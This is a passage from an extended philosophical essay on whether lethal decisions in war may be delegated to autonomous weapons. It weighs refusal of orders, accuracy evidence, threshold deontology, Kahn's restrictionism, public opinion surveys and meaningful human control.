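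They accept that this objection is not absolute and might be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes. They also accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell fighters from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the more capable mine would choose whom to kill. They would weigh that objection against the lives of the children the mine spared.

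Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, replies that a machine can't act for the wrong reasons either. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, so Young prefers a weapon incapable of hatred. This answers the example of the racist but not that of the sociopath, who troubles us because he has no moral reasons at all. Perhaps both cases trouble us mainly because we expect such men to break the rules eventually. If so, evidence that a machine would reliably follow the rules could remove our unease.

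Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the argument about reasons cuts both ways. They replace it with an argument about what soldiers owe each other:

1. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war. This lets both sides protect their own people.
2. A person can give up this right only to somebody capable of having duties, which requires understanding what a human life is worth.
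3. A machine can't understand this, because it has no life or projects of its own to value.
4. An officer can't pass his permission to kill on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers can't send them to another firm.
5. A soldier whom a machine attacks therefore still has his right, and the officer who sent the machine violates it.

No soldier signs this agreement. The claim is only that we can model soldiers as accepting it when they take on the role. This version doesn't require soldiers to have good motives, only to be capable of moral judgement, including judgement about whether to use a right they have. The example given is a landlord who could evict a tenant for unpaid rent but waits because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. Graves could likewise choose whether to use his right to shoot the bather.

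The fourth step is the weakest. Soldiers might reasonably agree that enemy officers may attack them with machines, especially if the machines recognised surrender better than frightened men do. The right would then belong to the officer, and the machine would be his weapon. Skerker and colleagues reply that a highly sophisticated machine does the targeting itself, so the officer can't count as the one who targets, but they grant that an unsophisticated machine is only a tool. A drone that compares a heat signature with a stored description is probably unsophisticated in this sense, so their argument might rule out only autonomous weapons more sophisticated than today's.

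They do not claim that their objection outweighs the benefits of fewer casualties, and one of the three admits to finding being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist. The argument does explain why someone might care about a capacity that soldiers often fail to use. Refusal is the clearest case, because a soldier who can refuse can save many lives even if he refuses only once.

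### Refusing an order

Soldiers have a duty to disobey orders that are plainly unlawful. On 29 October 1956, an Israeli commander ordered border police to shoot anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages. Many villagers were out at work and hadn't heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly fifty people as they came home. In most of the other villages, officers who had received the same order let people through. An Israeli court later held that soldiers must disobey an order so unlawful that it seems to have a black flag flying over it.

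If the commander had given the same order to autonomous guns, they would have treated all the villages alike. A built-in rule against shooting unarmed people might have saved the victims at Kafr Qasim, but without one the guns would have killed people in the other villages too. The outcome would have depended on who controlled the rule, and a commander willing to give such an order would probably have been willing to change the rule.

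Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers often commit crimes of their own accord. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes the writer Paul Scharre, who attributes to the roboticist Ronald Arkin the view that machines would not seek revenge or get angry or scared. This is a strong argument about crimes of passion, and surveys of soldiers' attitudes to misconduct support it, but the worst crimes in war have often been carried out in an orderly way.

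Renic and Schwarz (2023) base their argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* on these orderly crimes. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied massacres and identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people set their own judgement aside because a superior has approved the violence. Routinisation divides killing into small procedures, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation makes moral rules seem not to apply to the victims. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons intensify all three, because operators defer to computer output that seems more reliable than their own judgement, attend only to their own small task, and see people as objects that the software has classified.

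Their examples include Vietnam, where American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead. This gave soldiers a reason to count almost anyone they killed as an enemy, and a medic who served there said the system rewarded death and ruined their values. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, Renic told a 2024 conference in Vienna that he feared someone would program the category "military-age male" into a weapon. He was less worried about weapons that attack uniformed sailors far from any civilians.

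An obvious objection is that people did the killing in all of these cases. The men who inflated the body count misused their judgement to advance their careers, a motive a machine doesn't have. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that people are not a foolproof safeguard, and say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. Their history shows that an organisation can turn people into something like machines, which gives us less reason to expect conscience from its soldiers, but it doesn't show that machines would behave worse than people.

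Organised atrocity has seldom lacked willing people. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. Its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task, and about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward. By Browning's estimate, 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it or stopped before the end, but their refusals saved nobody that day.

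The best reply is that the massacre at Józefów still required hundreds of men. If one person in ten would refuse, an officer who needs 500 people to carry out a massacre should expect about 50 refusals, while an officer who needs a single operator has a 90 percent chance of meeting none. The first officer can usually replace those who refuse, but he has to find more people, and each of them might slow the killing down, warn the victims or talk about it later. The massacre at My Lai in Vietnam became public because soldiers told a comrade, Ron Ridenhour, who wrote to members of Congress in 1969. A weapon's records might be more accurate than soldiers' memories, but the army would control who saw them.

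Autonomous weapons could also reduce a government's need to prepare people to kill, though it would still need engineers, mechanics and an obedient commander. Saxon cites the historian Daniel Goldhagen's view that something profound must happen to people before they willingly take part in mass slaughter. If Goldhagen is right, a regime needs years of propaganda before it can rely on enough killers, and during those years people may flee or outsiders may intervene. By the same reasoning, soldiers' ability to refuse orders might be a check on seizures of power.

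People's ability to refuse to kill is therefore the strongest part of the conscience argument, but it supports a narrower requirement than having a person approve every shot. One operator who approves a thousand targets a day satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but provides almost none of the protection that came from needing hundreds of people who could each refuse. To keep this protection, an army would have to give several people the power to stop an attack and make sure the commander who orders it can't remove the weapon's restrictions alone.

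### Living with having killed

Skerker and colleagues think that a person who takes a life should at least be able to suffer over it. She might need a quiet moment afterwards or want to talk about it later. They think this is possible even for a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees his victims but knows that their lives matter to them as much as his does to him.

Renic and Schwarz describe Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt this weight severely. He played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, later became a psychiatric patient, and wrote about his guilt to the philosopher Günther Anders. Anders feared that modern technology was turning people into "screws in a machine" who took part in acts too large for them to imagine. But Eatherly's guilt came too late to help anyone in Hiroshima. Such guilt can be useful only if people foresee it and hesitate, or if those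 who feel it warn others. Saxon mentions Japanese veterans who believe that their generation's bitter memories kept their country peaceful after 1945.

Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary moral and psychological harm, so it must use autonomous weapons if they comply with the law as well as weapons with a human in the loop do and no other means would spare soldiers as much of that harm. This argument is serious because the burden of a war falls mainly on the few people who fight it, while voters who supported it may feel very little. It is a lot to ask a nineteen-year-old to risk lasting trauma so that his country remembers what killing means.

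Saxon argues that the loss falls on the people who would otherwise decide. Reasoning about grave choices is, in his view, part of human dignity, and people develop good judgement by making such choices and reflecting on them afterwards. As autonomous weapons make war faster, commanders will have fewer chances to do either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) calls a similar loss "moral deskilling". Saxon rejects the claim that a machine's decision also violates the dignity of the person it kills. The law of war doesn't require anyone to give an enemy a reason, and international courts have treated killing and outrages upon personal dignity as separate matters.

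Saxon distinguishes this from letting an autopilot fly an aeroplane, because keeping to an altitude normally takes little thought, whereas using lethal force involves principles that can conflict. But a commander who spends a week deciding where an autonomous weapon may operate and what it may attack may deliberate more than a rifleman with two seconds to react. Saxon's concern about speed is a better reason to slow autonomous weapons down than to ban them, and he allows delegation in extraordinary circumstances.

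He also accepts that leaving decisions to people may lead to more deaths, but argues that dignity must sometimes take priority even over the right to life. But the people who die are not the ones whose dignity he wants to protect. A commander could hardly tell a family living near a target that they must accept a greater risk of death so that he can keep using his own judgement. The commander could more reasonably cite the risk that officers will lose the skill to take over from faulty machines, but that is an argument about saving lives later.

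### Whether killing at no risk makes war easier to start

The Vatican text says that technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the American Catholic bishops, adds that making war seem less burdensome will make leaders readier to start one. Speakers at the Vienna conference broadly agreed. This is plausible, since leaders fear the political consequences of soldiers' deaths, but neither the guide nor Computer Weekly's report of the conference gives evidence for it.

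Drones provide some evidence, because they removed the risk to the attacker while leaving the decision with people. Barack Obama, who greatly expanded American drone strikes, said in 2020 that the machinery had started "becoming too easy" and that he had to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". Renic and Schwarz add that the United States first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, but that its standards slipped as the strikes became routine.

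The number of strikes is harder to interpret. By independent counts, the United States carried out roughly 50 drone strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush and more than 350 under Obama. But the annual number peaked at over 100 in 2010 and had fallen to a handful by 2016. Drones had not become harder to use, so policy evidently mattered as well as ease. Nobody knows what the United States would have done without drones. They led to more killing if the alternative was to do nothing, but may have led to less if it was a ground offensive.

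By removing the risk to a country's own forces, drones may make it easier to begin using force and also easier to stop before a war. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke report in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that Americans in their survey experiments were more willing to support an operation by drones than one by ground troops. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

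A lower threshold for going to war isn't always bad. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, the United States was very reluctant to intervene in the Rwandan genocide the following spring. A government that could have intervened without risking its soldiers might have saved many people. But a lower threshold is still a concern, because governments start wars for bad reasons more often than they stop genocides.

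All of this evidence is about removing risk, which remotely piloted drones have already done. Autonomous weapons would also remove the need for a crew. In 2015 the US Air Force planned to cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because it was losing exhausted operators faster than it could train new ones. With autonomous drones, a shortage of crews would no longer limit the number of patrols.

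## Whether better results would justify delegating

People who are exhausted or afraid also kill the wrong people. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint panics and shoots a girl in an approaching car, although the army owned a machine that would have recognised her as a child and held fire. If her parents ask why the army didn't use it, a commander who accepts the two reasons has to answer that a person ought to make such decisions, even when people make them worse. According to the efficiency objection, nobody could justify that answer to the parents. In steps, the objection is:

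1. An army must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in its choice of weapon.
2. In some attacks, an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than any other feasible means, including a soldier advised by the same sensors and software.
3. Whatever is lost when no person decides matters less than those civilians' lives.
4. In those attacks, the army must therefore use the autonomous weapon.

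Whether such attacks exist is a factual question. Defenders of autonomous weapons often compare the machine with a soldier who has no such help, which makes their case too easy to argue.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He does not expect them to be perfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gives six reasons:

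- A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure what it is looking at.
- It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- Engineers can build it without emotions such as anger and frustration.
- It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that contradicts what they expect.
- It can combine information from more sources before firing than a person could in the same time.
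- Working alongside soldiers, it could record and report their crimes, which might deter them.

His example of scenario fulfilment is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's radar data showed the plane climbing, but crew members believed it was descending towards them.

Several of these advantages don't require a machine to make the decision. A remotely operated gun can also wait to fire, because its operator is safe. A soldier can look at the radar picture, and a robot can report war crimes without firing at anyone. Autonomy itself adds speed and removes the operator's emotions and fixed expectations from the moment of firing. This could still save lives, since, as Arkin notes, people have misused remotely piloted drones even though the crews were in no danger. But software can misjudge a scene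 unlike its training data, even when it assigns high confidence to the result.

Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team survey (MHAT IV), in which the US Army questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in the late summer of 2006. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants, and troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17 percent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* uses the same survey for its figures on troops who would not report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

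| Answer in MHAT IV, as Arkin lists it | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures are bad, but they don't measure wrongful killing. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains that "mistreating" meant stealing, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. An airborne weapon can't kick someone during a house search, but we can't infer from that how often it would bomb the wrong house. Wood also quotes the general who presented the results as saying that troops with these attitudes had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent who said they had.

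Soldiers' conduct can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders used clips from films such as *Platoon* to discuss how to treat civilians. The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Beforehand, 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers reported needlessly damaging or destroying property. About three months afterwards, 5.0 percent of 421 did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 percent.

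This was not a randomised trial. The researchers surveyed different samples at different points in the deployment, and violence in Iraq had fallen between the surveys, which matters because intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Even so, the study suggests that an army worried about the MHAT IV findings could try training its soldiers before replacing them with machines. A fair test would compare the machine with soldiers who have had the training.

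Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that machines could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". If they did, he thinks there might be a moral imperative to use them. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies should use precision-guided bombs in cities, although a person still chooses the target of such a bomb. He also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards.

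### The argument from precision

Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) argues that a country whose weapons have to wait for "the slow human brain" may lose its next war. It also points out that people controlled the missile that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and claims that an up-to-date autonomous weapon could have identified the plane as a civilian airliner in 50 milliseconds. That may be true, but a launcher under human control could run the same check and warn its crew, or block firing until they had dealt with the warning.

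A 2018 US working paper for the CCW on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies made a similar argument, that automating the selection and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. Some of its other examples, such as munitions that disarm themselves, make weapons safer without automating the choice of target. A more recent defence, *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, says that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy already contains the kind of rules the UN General Assembly has called for, and that this should ease some of the concerns. Such rules are worth having, but they are not evidence of how many civilians the weapons would kill.

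Some critics accept part of the argument. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy, but he says the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than other critics have acknowledged.

### What is known about accuracy in combat

The most quoted figures come from the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so software that can steer the last stretch helps greatly. But in most such attacks, a pilot has already chosen the target. The figures measure how often the drone hits what the pilot aimed at, so they count a hit as a success even if the pilot chose the wrong car.

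There is less evidence about choosing targets. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the United States reportedly used AI to select targets for its air strikes on Iran in 2026, which allowed it to hit an unprecedented number in a short time. Reports of civilian casualties followed. Nobody can say whether the software made those strikes more or less accurate than earlier ones without knowing which targets it proposed, what people did with the proposals and who died at each site.

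Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Newer software probably does better. But telling a fighter from a farmer is harder than identifying a tank, and a soldier's advantage at that task could be larger or smaller.

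Nearly all of this information comes from armed forces, companies that sell the systems, or journalists who rely on people inside both. They have reasons to exaggerate and are often the only ones with the data. An army could produce better evidence by running the software silently alongside its soldiers, recording whom it would have attacked, and letting independent investigators establish who those people were. Identifying someone would be difficult when the soldiers held fire, because the person would walk away. No army appears to have published such a study of software that selects people.

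The investigators would also have to consider the number of attacks. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill one person in 5 percent of them, 50 people die wrongfully. A machine that wrongly kills one person in 3 percent of the same number of attacks would kill 30. But if the machine is so fast and cheap that the army makes 2,000 attacks, it wrongly kills 60. The extra attacks might shorten the war, and the investigators would have to consider that too.

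The most useful comparison would include soldiers who can veto the machine. Suppose the software selects targets and a soldier can only cancel its attacks. He can't add innocent people to its targets, so as long as the delay does no harm, he can't raise the number of wrongful deaths above the software's own 30. If his errors (5 percent) were independent of the software's (3 percent), both would be wrong in only 0.15 percent of decisions, or one or two deaths in 1,000. In practice, their errors would overlap a good deal, because both rely on the same images and people learn to trust software that is usually right. But a soldier who caught only one in ten of the software's errors would still save three of those 30 people.

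Adding a veto therefore leads to more deaths only if the soldier is too slow or cancels attacks that would have protected somebody. While he hesitates, a gunman may shoot a hostage, or a bus may drive into the missile's path. The second premise of the efficiency objection is most plausible where there is no time for a veto. Missile defence is the clearest example, but the concerns about irreversibility and inhumanity hardly apply to interceptors. The objection is much weaker for a planned strike on a house, which can usually be delayed by a minute.

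### Thirty deaths against fifty, and against five hundred

Some conflicts may remain, for instance when events move too fast for a veto. Suppose that in one such campaign a machine would wrongly kill 30 people and soldiers would wrongly kill 50. In another, the machine would again wrongly kill 30, but soldiers would wrongly kill 500. Assume that these numbers are certain and that everything else is equal. Whether an opponent of delegation should still choose soldiers in each campaign depends on how strong irreversibility and inhumanity are as reasons.

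| Strength of the two reasons | Machine 30, soldiers 50 | Machine 30, soldiers 500 |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute bar | Soldiers, with 20 more wrongful deaths | Soldiers, with 470 more wrongful deaths |
| A bar that yields at 100 lives saved | Soldiers, with 20 more wrongful deaths | Machine |
| One consideration among others | Depends on its weight | Machine, unless the weight is very large |

The advantage of an absolute bar is that no government can get around it with optimistic forecasts. People defend other absolute rules, such as the ban on torture, by distinguishing what we do from what we fail to prevent. If the police refuse to torture a suspect and his accomplice then kills someone, the accomplice is the killer. That defence doesn't work here, because the army's own soldiers would kill the additional 470 people. They would do it by mistake, but the commander who sent them would have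 known to expect about 500 such mistakes. It is very hard to see how a rule meant to express respect for human life could require the commander to send them.

A prohibition that gives way when enough lives are at stake avoids that result. Philosophers call this threshold deontology. Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, but so do speed limits. A worse problem is deciding whether to count the lives saved in each campaign separately or together. Saving 20 lives in one campaign doesn't reach a threshold of 100, but saving 20 in each of five campaigns does. Governments buy weapons for decades, so it seems right to count over the whole period, and then even a small advantage will eventually pass almost any threshold. A defender could instead set the threshold as a proportion, such as requiring the machine to cut wrongful deaths by at least half. The machine cuts them by 40 percent in the first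 campaign, which would fail that test, and by 94 percent in the second, which would pass.

If the lack of human judgement is **one consideration among others**, we have to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the machine also kills 970 enemy fighters lawfully, so that 1,000 people die without anyone having judged the attack. Let *k* be how bad the lack of judgement is for each of them, as a fraction of a wrongful death. In the first campaign, the machine is the better choice if 30 + 1,000*k* is less than 50, so *k* must be below one-fiftieth. In the second, *k* only has to be below 0.47. Somebody who would send soldiers in the first campaign therefore has to believe that 50 fighters killed without human judgement suffer a wrong as serious, in total, as the death of one innocent person. That isn't absurd. But somebody who would send soldiers in the second has to believe that two or three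 such fighters suffer a wrong that serious, which is hard to believe of men whom the army may lawfully kill anyway.

Irreversibility hardly affects these results, because all the deaths are permanent. However, the risk of shared software faults is a reason to question whether the 30 is certain.

The 30 people the machine kills might also include some who would have survived if the army had sent soldiers, and their families could complain that they died to reduce the total number of deaths. But if 10,000 civilians live in the area and nobody knows beforehand who will die, the machine lowers each person's risk from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, so at that point they all have a reason to prefer it.

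The weighing view is the easiest to defend. Irreversibility and inhumanity can still decide close cases under it, and it explains why an army should accept a slightly less accurate procedure that keeps a person responsible. But it can't support a rule against delegating that would hold no matter how good the machines became.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, defend something close to an absolute bar. They argue that good consequences can't override duties and rights wherever people's lives are at stake. They base this on peremptory norms of international law, which allow no exceptions for the greater good. The ban on torture is a standard example. They assume, without arguing at length, that the basic principles of the law of war, human rights law and criminal law have this status. Even if they are right, it is legally unclear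 whether a killing without human judgement violates one of those principles, and supporters and opponents of the dignity argument disagree about this.

### Kahn's restrictions instead of a ban

The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that dignity itself sometimes requires an army to use autonomous weapons. He calls his position Restrictionism, in contrast to the Prohibitionism of writers such as Asaro. Restrictionism permits using these weapons in a just war if the action is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, doesn't target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them.

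Kahn develops the view through three versions of an invented case. An officer called Gamma has to capture a position, Point Delta.

- In Case 1, Gamma expects the only available soldiers to attack non-combatants, but has advanced autonomous weapons that would distinguish them from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks Gamma may use the weapons.
- In Case 2, capturing the position would also prevent the enemy from committing large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. Kahn thinks Gamma must use them.
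- In Case 3, a better company of soldiers is available that would probably behave lawfully, but the machines would still be more accurate. Kahn thinks Gamma must use the machines even then, unless there are countervailing considerations.

Kahn grants for the sake of argument that killing people by machine expresses contempt for them. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and enslavement violate, from non-basic dignity. In his view, failing to protect civilians violates their basic dignity because it leads to the deaths of people who chose not to fight. Contempt for a combatant violates only his non-basic dignity, because the attitude doesn't by itself damage his ability to direct his own life. Kahn thinks basic dignity has almost absolute priority, so he puts protecting civilians ahead of avoiding contempt for combatants.

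This is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that dignity counts only against machines, but it is almost as rigid as the view it opposes. If protecting civilians always comes first, Gamma would have to use the machines to reduce wrongful deaths from 50 to 49, however many combatants were treated with contempt as a result. Kahn admits that he asserts the priority "rather dogmatically", and a defender of the dignity argument will say that basic dignity also includes having somebody judge whether there is reason to kill you. In Case 1, Gamma's army should also ask why it has a company that it expects to commit war crimes.

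Kahn accepted in 2022 that there were few if any contexts in which autonomous weapons could be expected to distinguish better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. In practice, he disagrees with the prohibitionists about research. They would stop developing the weapons, while he thinks governments should continue because machines good enough for Case 3 might one day exist.

### Counting effects beyond the battlefield

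Amoroso and Tamburrini's discussion of consequences is more persuasive than their appeal to peremptory norms. They distinguish narrow arguments, based only on what happens on the battlefield, from wide ones, which also include effects on peace and security. Arkin's argument is narrow. It assumes that adopting autonomous weapons would change nothing outside the battlefield, but Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree. They expect an arms race, weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators, faster battles, unpredictable encounters between opposing systems, and governments that go to war more readily because fewer of their soldiers would die. Swarms of fast autonomous weapons might destroy a country's nuclear arsenal before it could retaliate, which would give its enemy a reason to strike first.

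More frequent wars could offset the gains in the earlier example. If machines reduce wrongful deaths from 50 to 30 per war, the benefit disappears once wars become two-thirds more frequent. If they reduce them from 500 to 30, wars would have to become almost 17 times as frequent. Additional wars also kill soldiers and destroy homes, so the true break-even points are lower. Even a moderate increase in war would therefore outweigh a small gain in accuracy, but probably not a very large one.

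It is uncertain whether wars would become more frequent, since the evidence from remotely piloted drones is mixed. Amoroso and Tamburrini's main example is Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans to attack, apparently because their publics and legislatures disapproved. They infer that governments would escape this restraint if no soldiers were at risk. But the planned strikes relied largely on cruise missiles and would have put few soldiers in danger, so the case suggests that voters can restrain a government even when its own forces are fairly safe.

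Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the harms of allowing autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits, but they estimate neither. They also acknowledge that defensive systems such as Iron Dome aren't destabilising, and that states could agree on restrictions short of a complete ban. Their argument doesn't always apply to the same machines as the objections based on irreversibility and inhumanity. An unarmed underwater drone that tracks nuclear missile submarines kills nobody, but they would support prohibiting it because it could undermine deterrence by making the submarines easier to find.

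Their argument is about which rule all states should adopt. A commander deciding whether to use a machine in one attack has almost no influence on the arms race or the frequency of wars. If the weapons already exist and her enemy uses them too, she can hardly justify her choice to the parents at the checkpoint by citing these wider effects. The effects are a much better argument for diplomats negotiating a treaty, who can affect how many countries have such weapons.

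### What the public thinks, and whether it matters

Campaigners often cite public opposition to autonomous weapons. This opposition has some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 71 percent of respondents would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60 percent would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons.

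In a 2015 American experiment covered by the same review, support for the weapons depended heavily on how the researchers described them. Support was 61 percent when they described the weapons as protecting American soldiers and more effective than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they described them as offensive and no more effective. It is unclear how much of the 20-point difference came from effectiveness, because the descriptions also differed on the weapons' purpose. A "more effective" weapon also doesn't necessarily kill fewer civilians.

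*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons were more or less prone to error than human-operated ones. It found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. If this is right, much of the American opposition is about mistakes, and would weaken if the machines made fewer of them. A 2024 Japanese survey summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found no significant preference for remote control over full autonomy, although respondents did care about protecting civilians.

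In the largest recent study, by Jungherr and colleagues, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers asked about six military uses of AI that differed in whether they were lethal and how much they left to the machine. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries.

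People who opposed in principle letting machines make life-and-death decisions tended to be less supportive of that use, but not broadly less supportive of military AI. Across the six uses, the best predictor of support was believing that AI is beneficial in general, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of them may consider military AI strategically necessary.

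The nine-country study shows that people in different societies distinguish fully autonomous killing from other military uses of AI. It doesn't show whether they would still oppose autonomous killing if it saved lives, because the researchers deliberately left out opposition that depends on results. Researchers could find out by describing the two campaigns above and asking people to choose in each case. Only people who choose soldiers both times, even when the soldiers' victims rise from 50 to 500, treat the reasons as an absolute bar.

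Even a unanimous answer would not settle whether delegation is wrong, since large majorities have approved of slavery and public executions. Most respondents in these surveys also live far from any war, so they mainly report how they feel about weapons that other people will face. A poll of villagers in a war zone would better show what those villagers would accept, but it couldn't establish what an army owes a captured or wounded enemy.

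Public opinion is direct evidence for claims that are partly about what people think. Sparrow's argument that killing by robot insults the enemy depends on people regarding it as an insult. To test it, a researcher would have to ask people whether using the weapon shows contempt for its victims, because someone can support a weapon despite thinking that it does, or oppose it only because it is inaccurate. Opinion also affects which treaties governments can ratify. The Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience, might give opinion a little more authority, but lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon on its own, and the 2015 American experiment suggests that opinion can shift by 20 points when a researcher changes the description.

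## What a human decision has to consist of

People who oppose autonomous killing want a person to decide, and armies that use targeting software usually reply that a person already does. That person is often an officer who reads a proposed target on a screen and presses a button to approve it. She may have spent an hour studying video of the site, or she may have four hundred more targets to review by noon. If the only requirement is that a person press the button, both cases meet it.

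Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard that a person must understand a use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it, not merely approve it. The US Department of Defense set a looser standard in its 2012 directive. As quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves open how much judgment is appropriate.

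### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives the philosophical account that later writers mostly build on. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that investigators can always follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

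Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. If a missile hits a house full of fighters, the test is whether the system would still have fired it if a wedding party had been there instead. The "system" includes people and procedures as well as software, so it makes no difference to tracking whether a program would have recognised the guests or an officer would have seen them and cancelled the strike.

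An autonomous weapon could therefore satisfy both conditions if it reliably spared the people its users had reason to spare and its commander understood it well. Even a weapon that needs a person's approval could fail both. Unlike the standard defined above, the 2018 account doesn't require anyone to decide on the particular attack, so somebody who accepts the dignity argument has to add that requirement.

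It also matters which reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action in time, and more distant ones. An officer's intention to hit certain coordinates is proximal, while her aim of weakening the enemy's navy without killing children is more distant. A missile that lands within a metre of the coordinates has tracked her intention even if it kills children. The same paper reports the view that the reasons must be ones people ought to have, not just ones that happen to motivate them. Otherwise a weapon that carried out a massacre as its operators intended would count as under meaningful control.

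### Who answers for a wrongful death

Tracing is meant to close the responsibility gap, so that somebody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes avoiding such gaps as the purpose of the right kind of control. Robert Sparrow gave the problem its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007), nine years before his article on respect for the enemy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

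1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the machine's limits and it then did something they could not foresee.
3. The commander is not responsible if he could neither predict nor control which targets it would choose.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
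5. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who can act on their own but aren't fully responsible for what they do.

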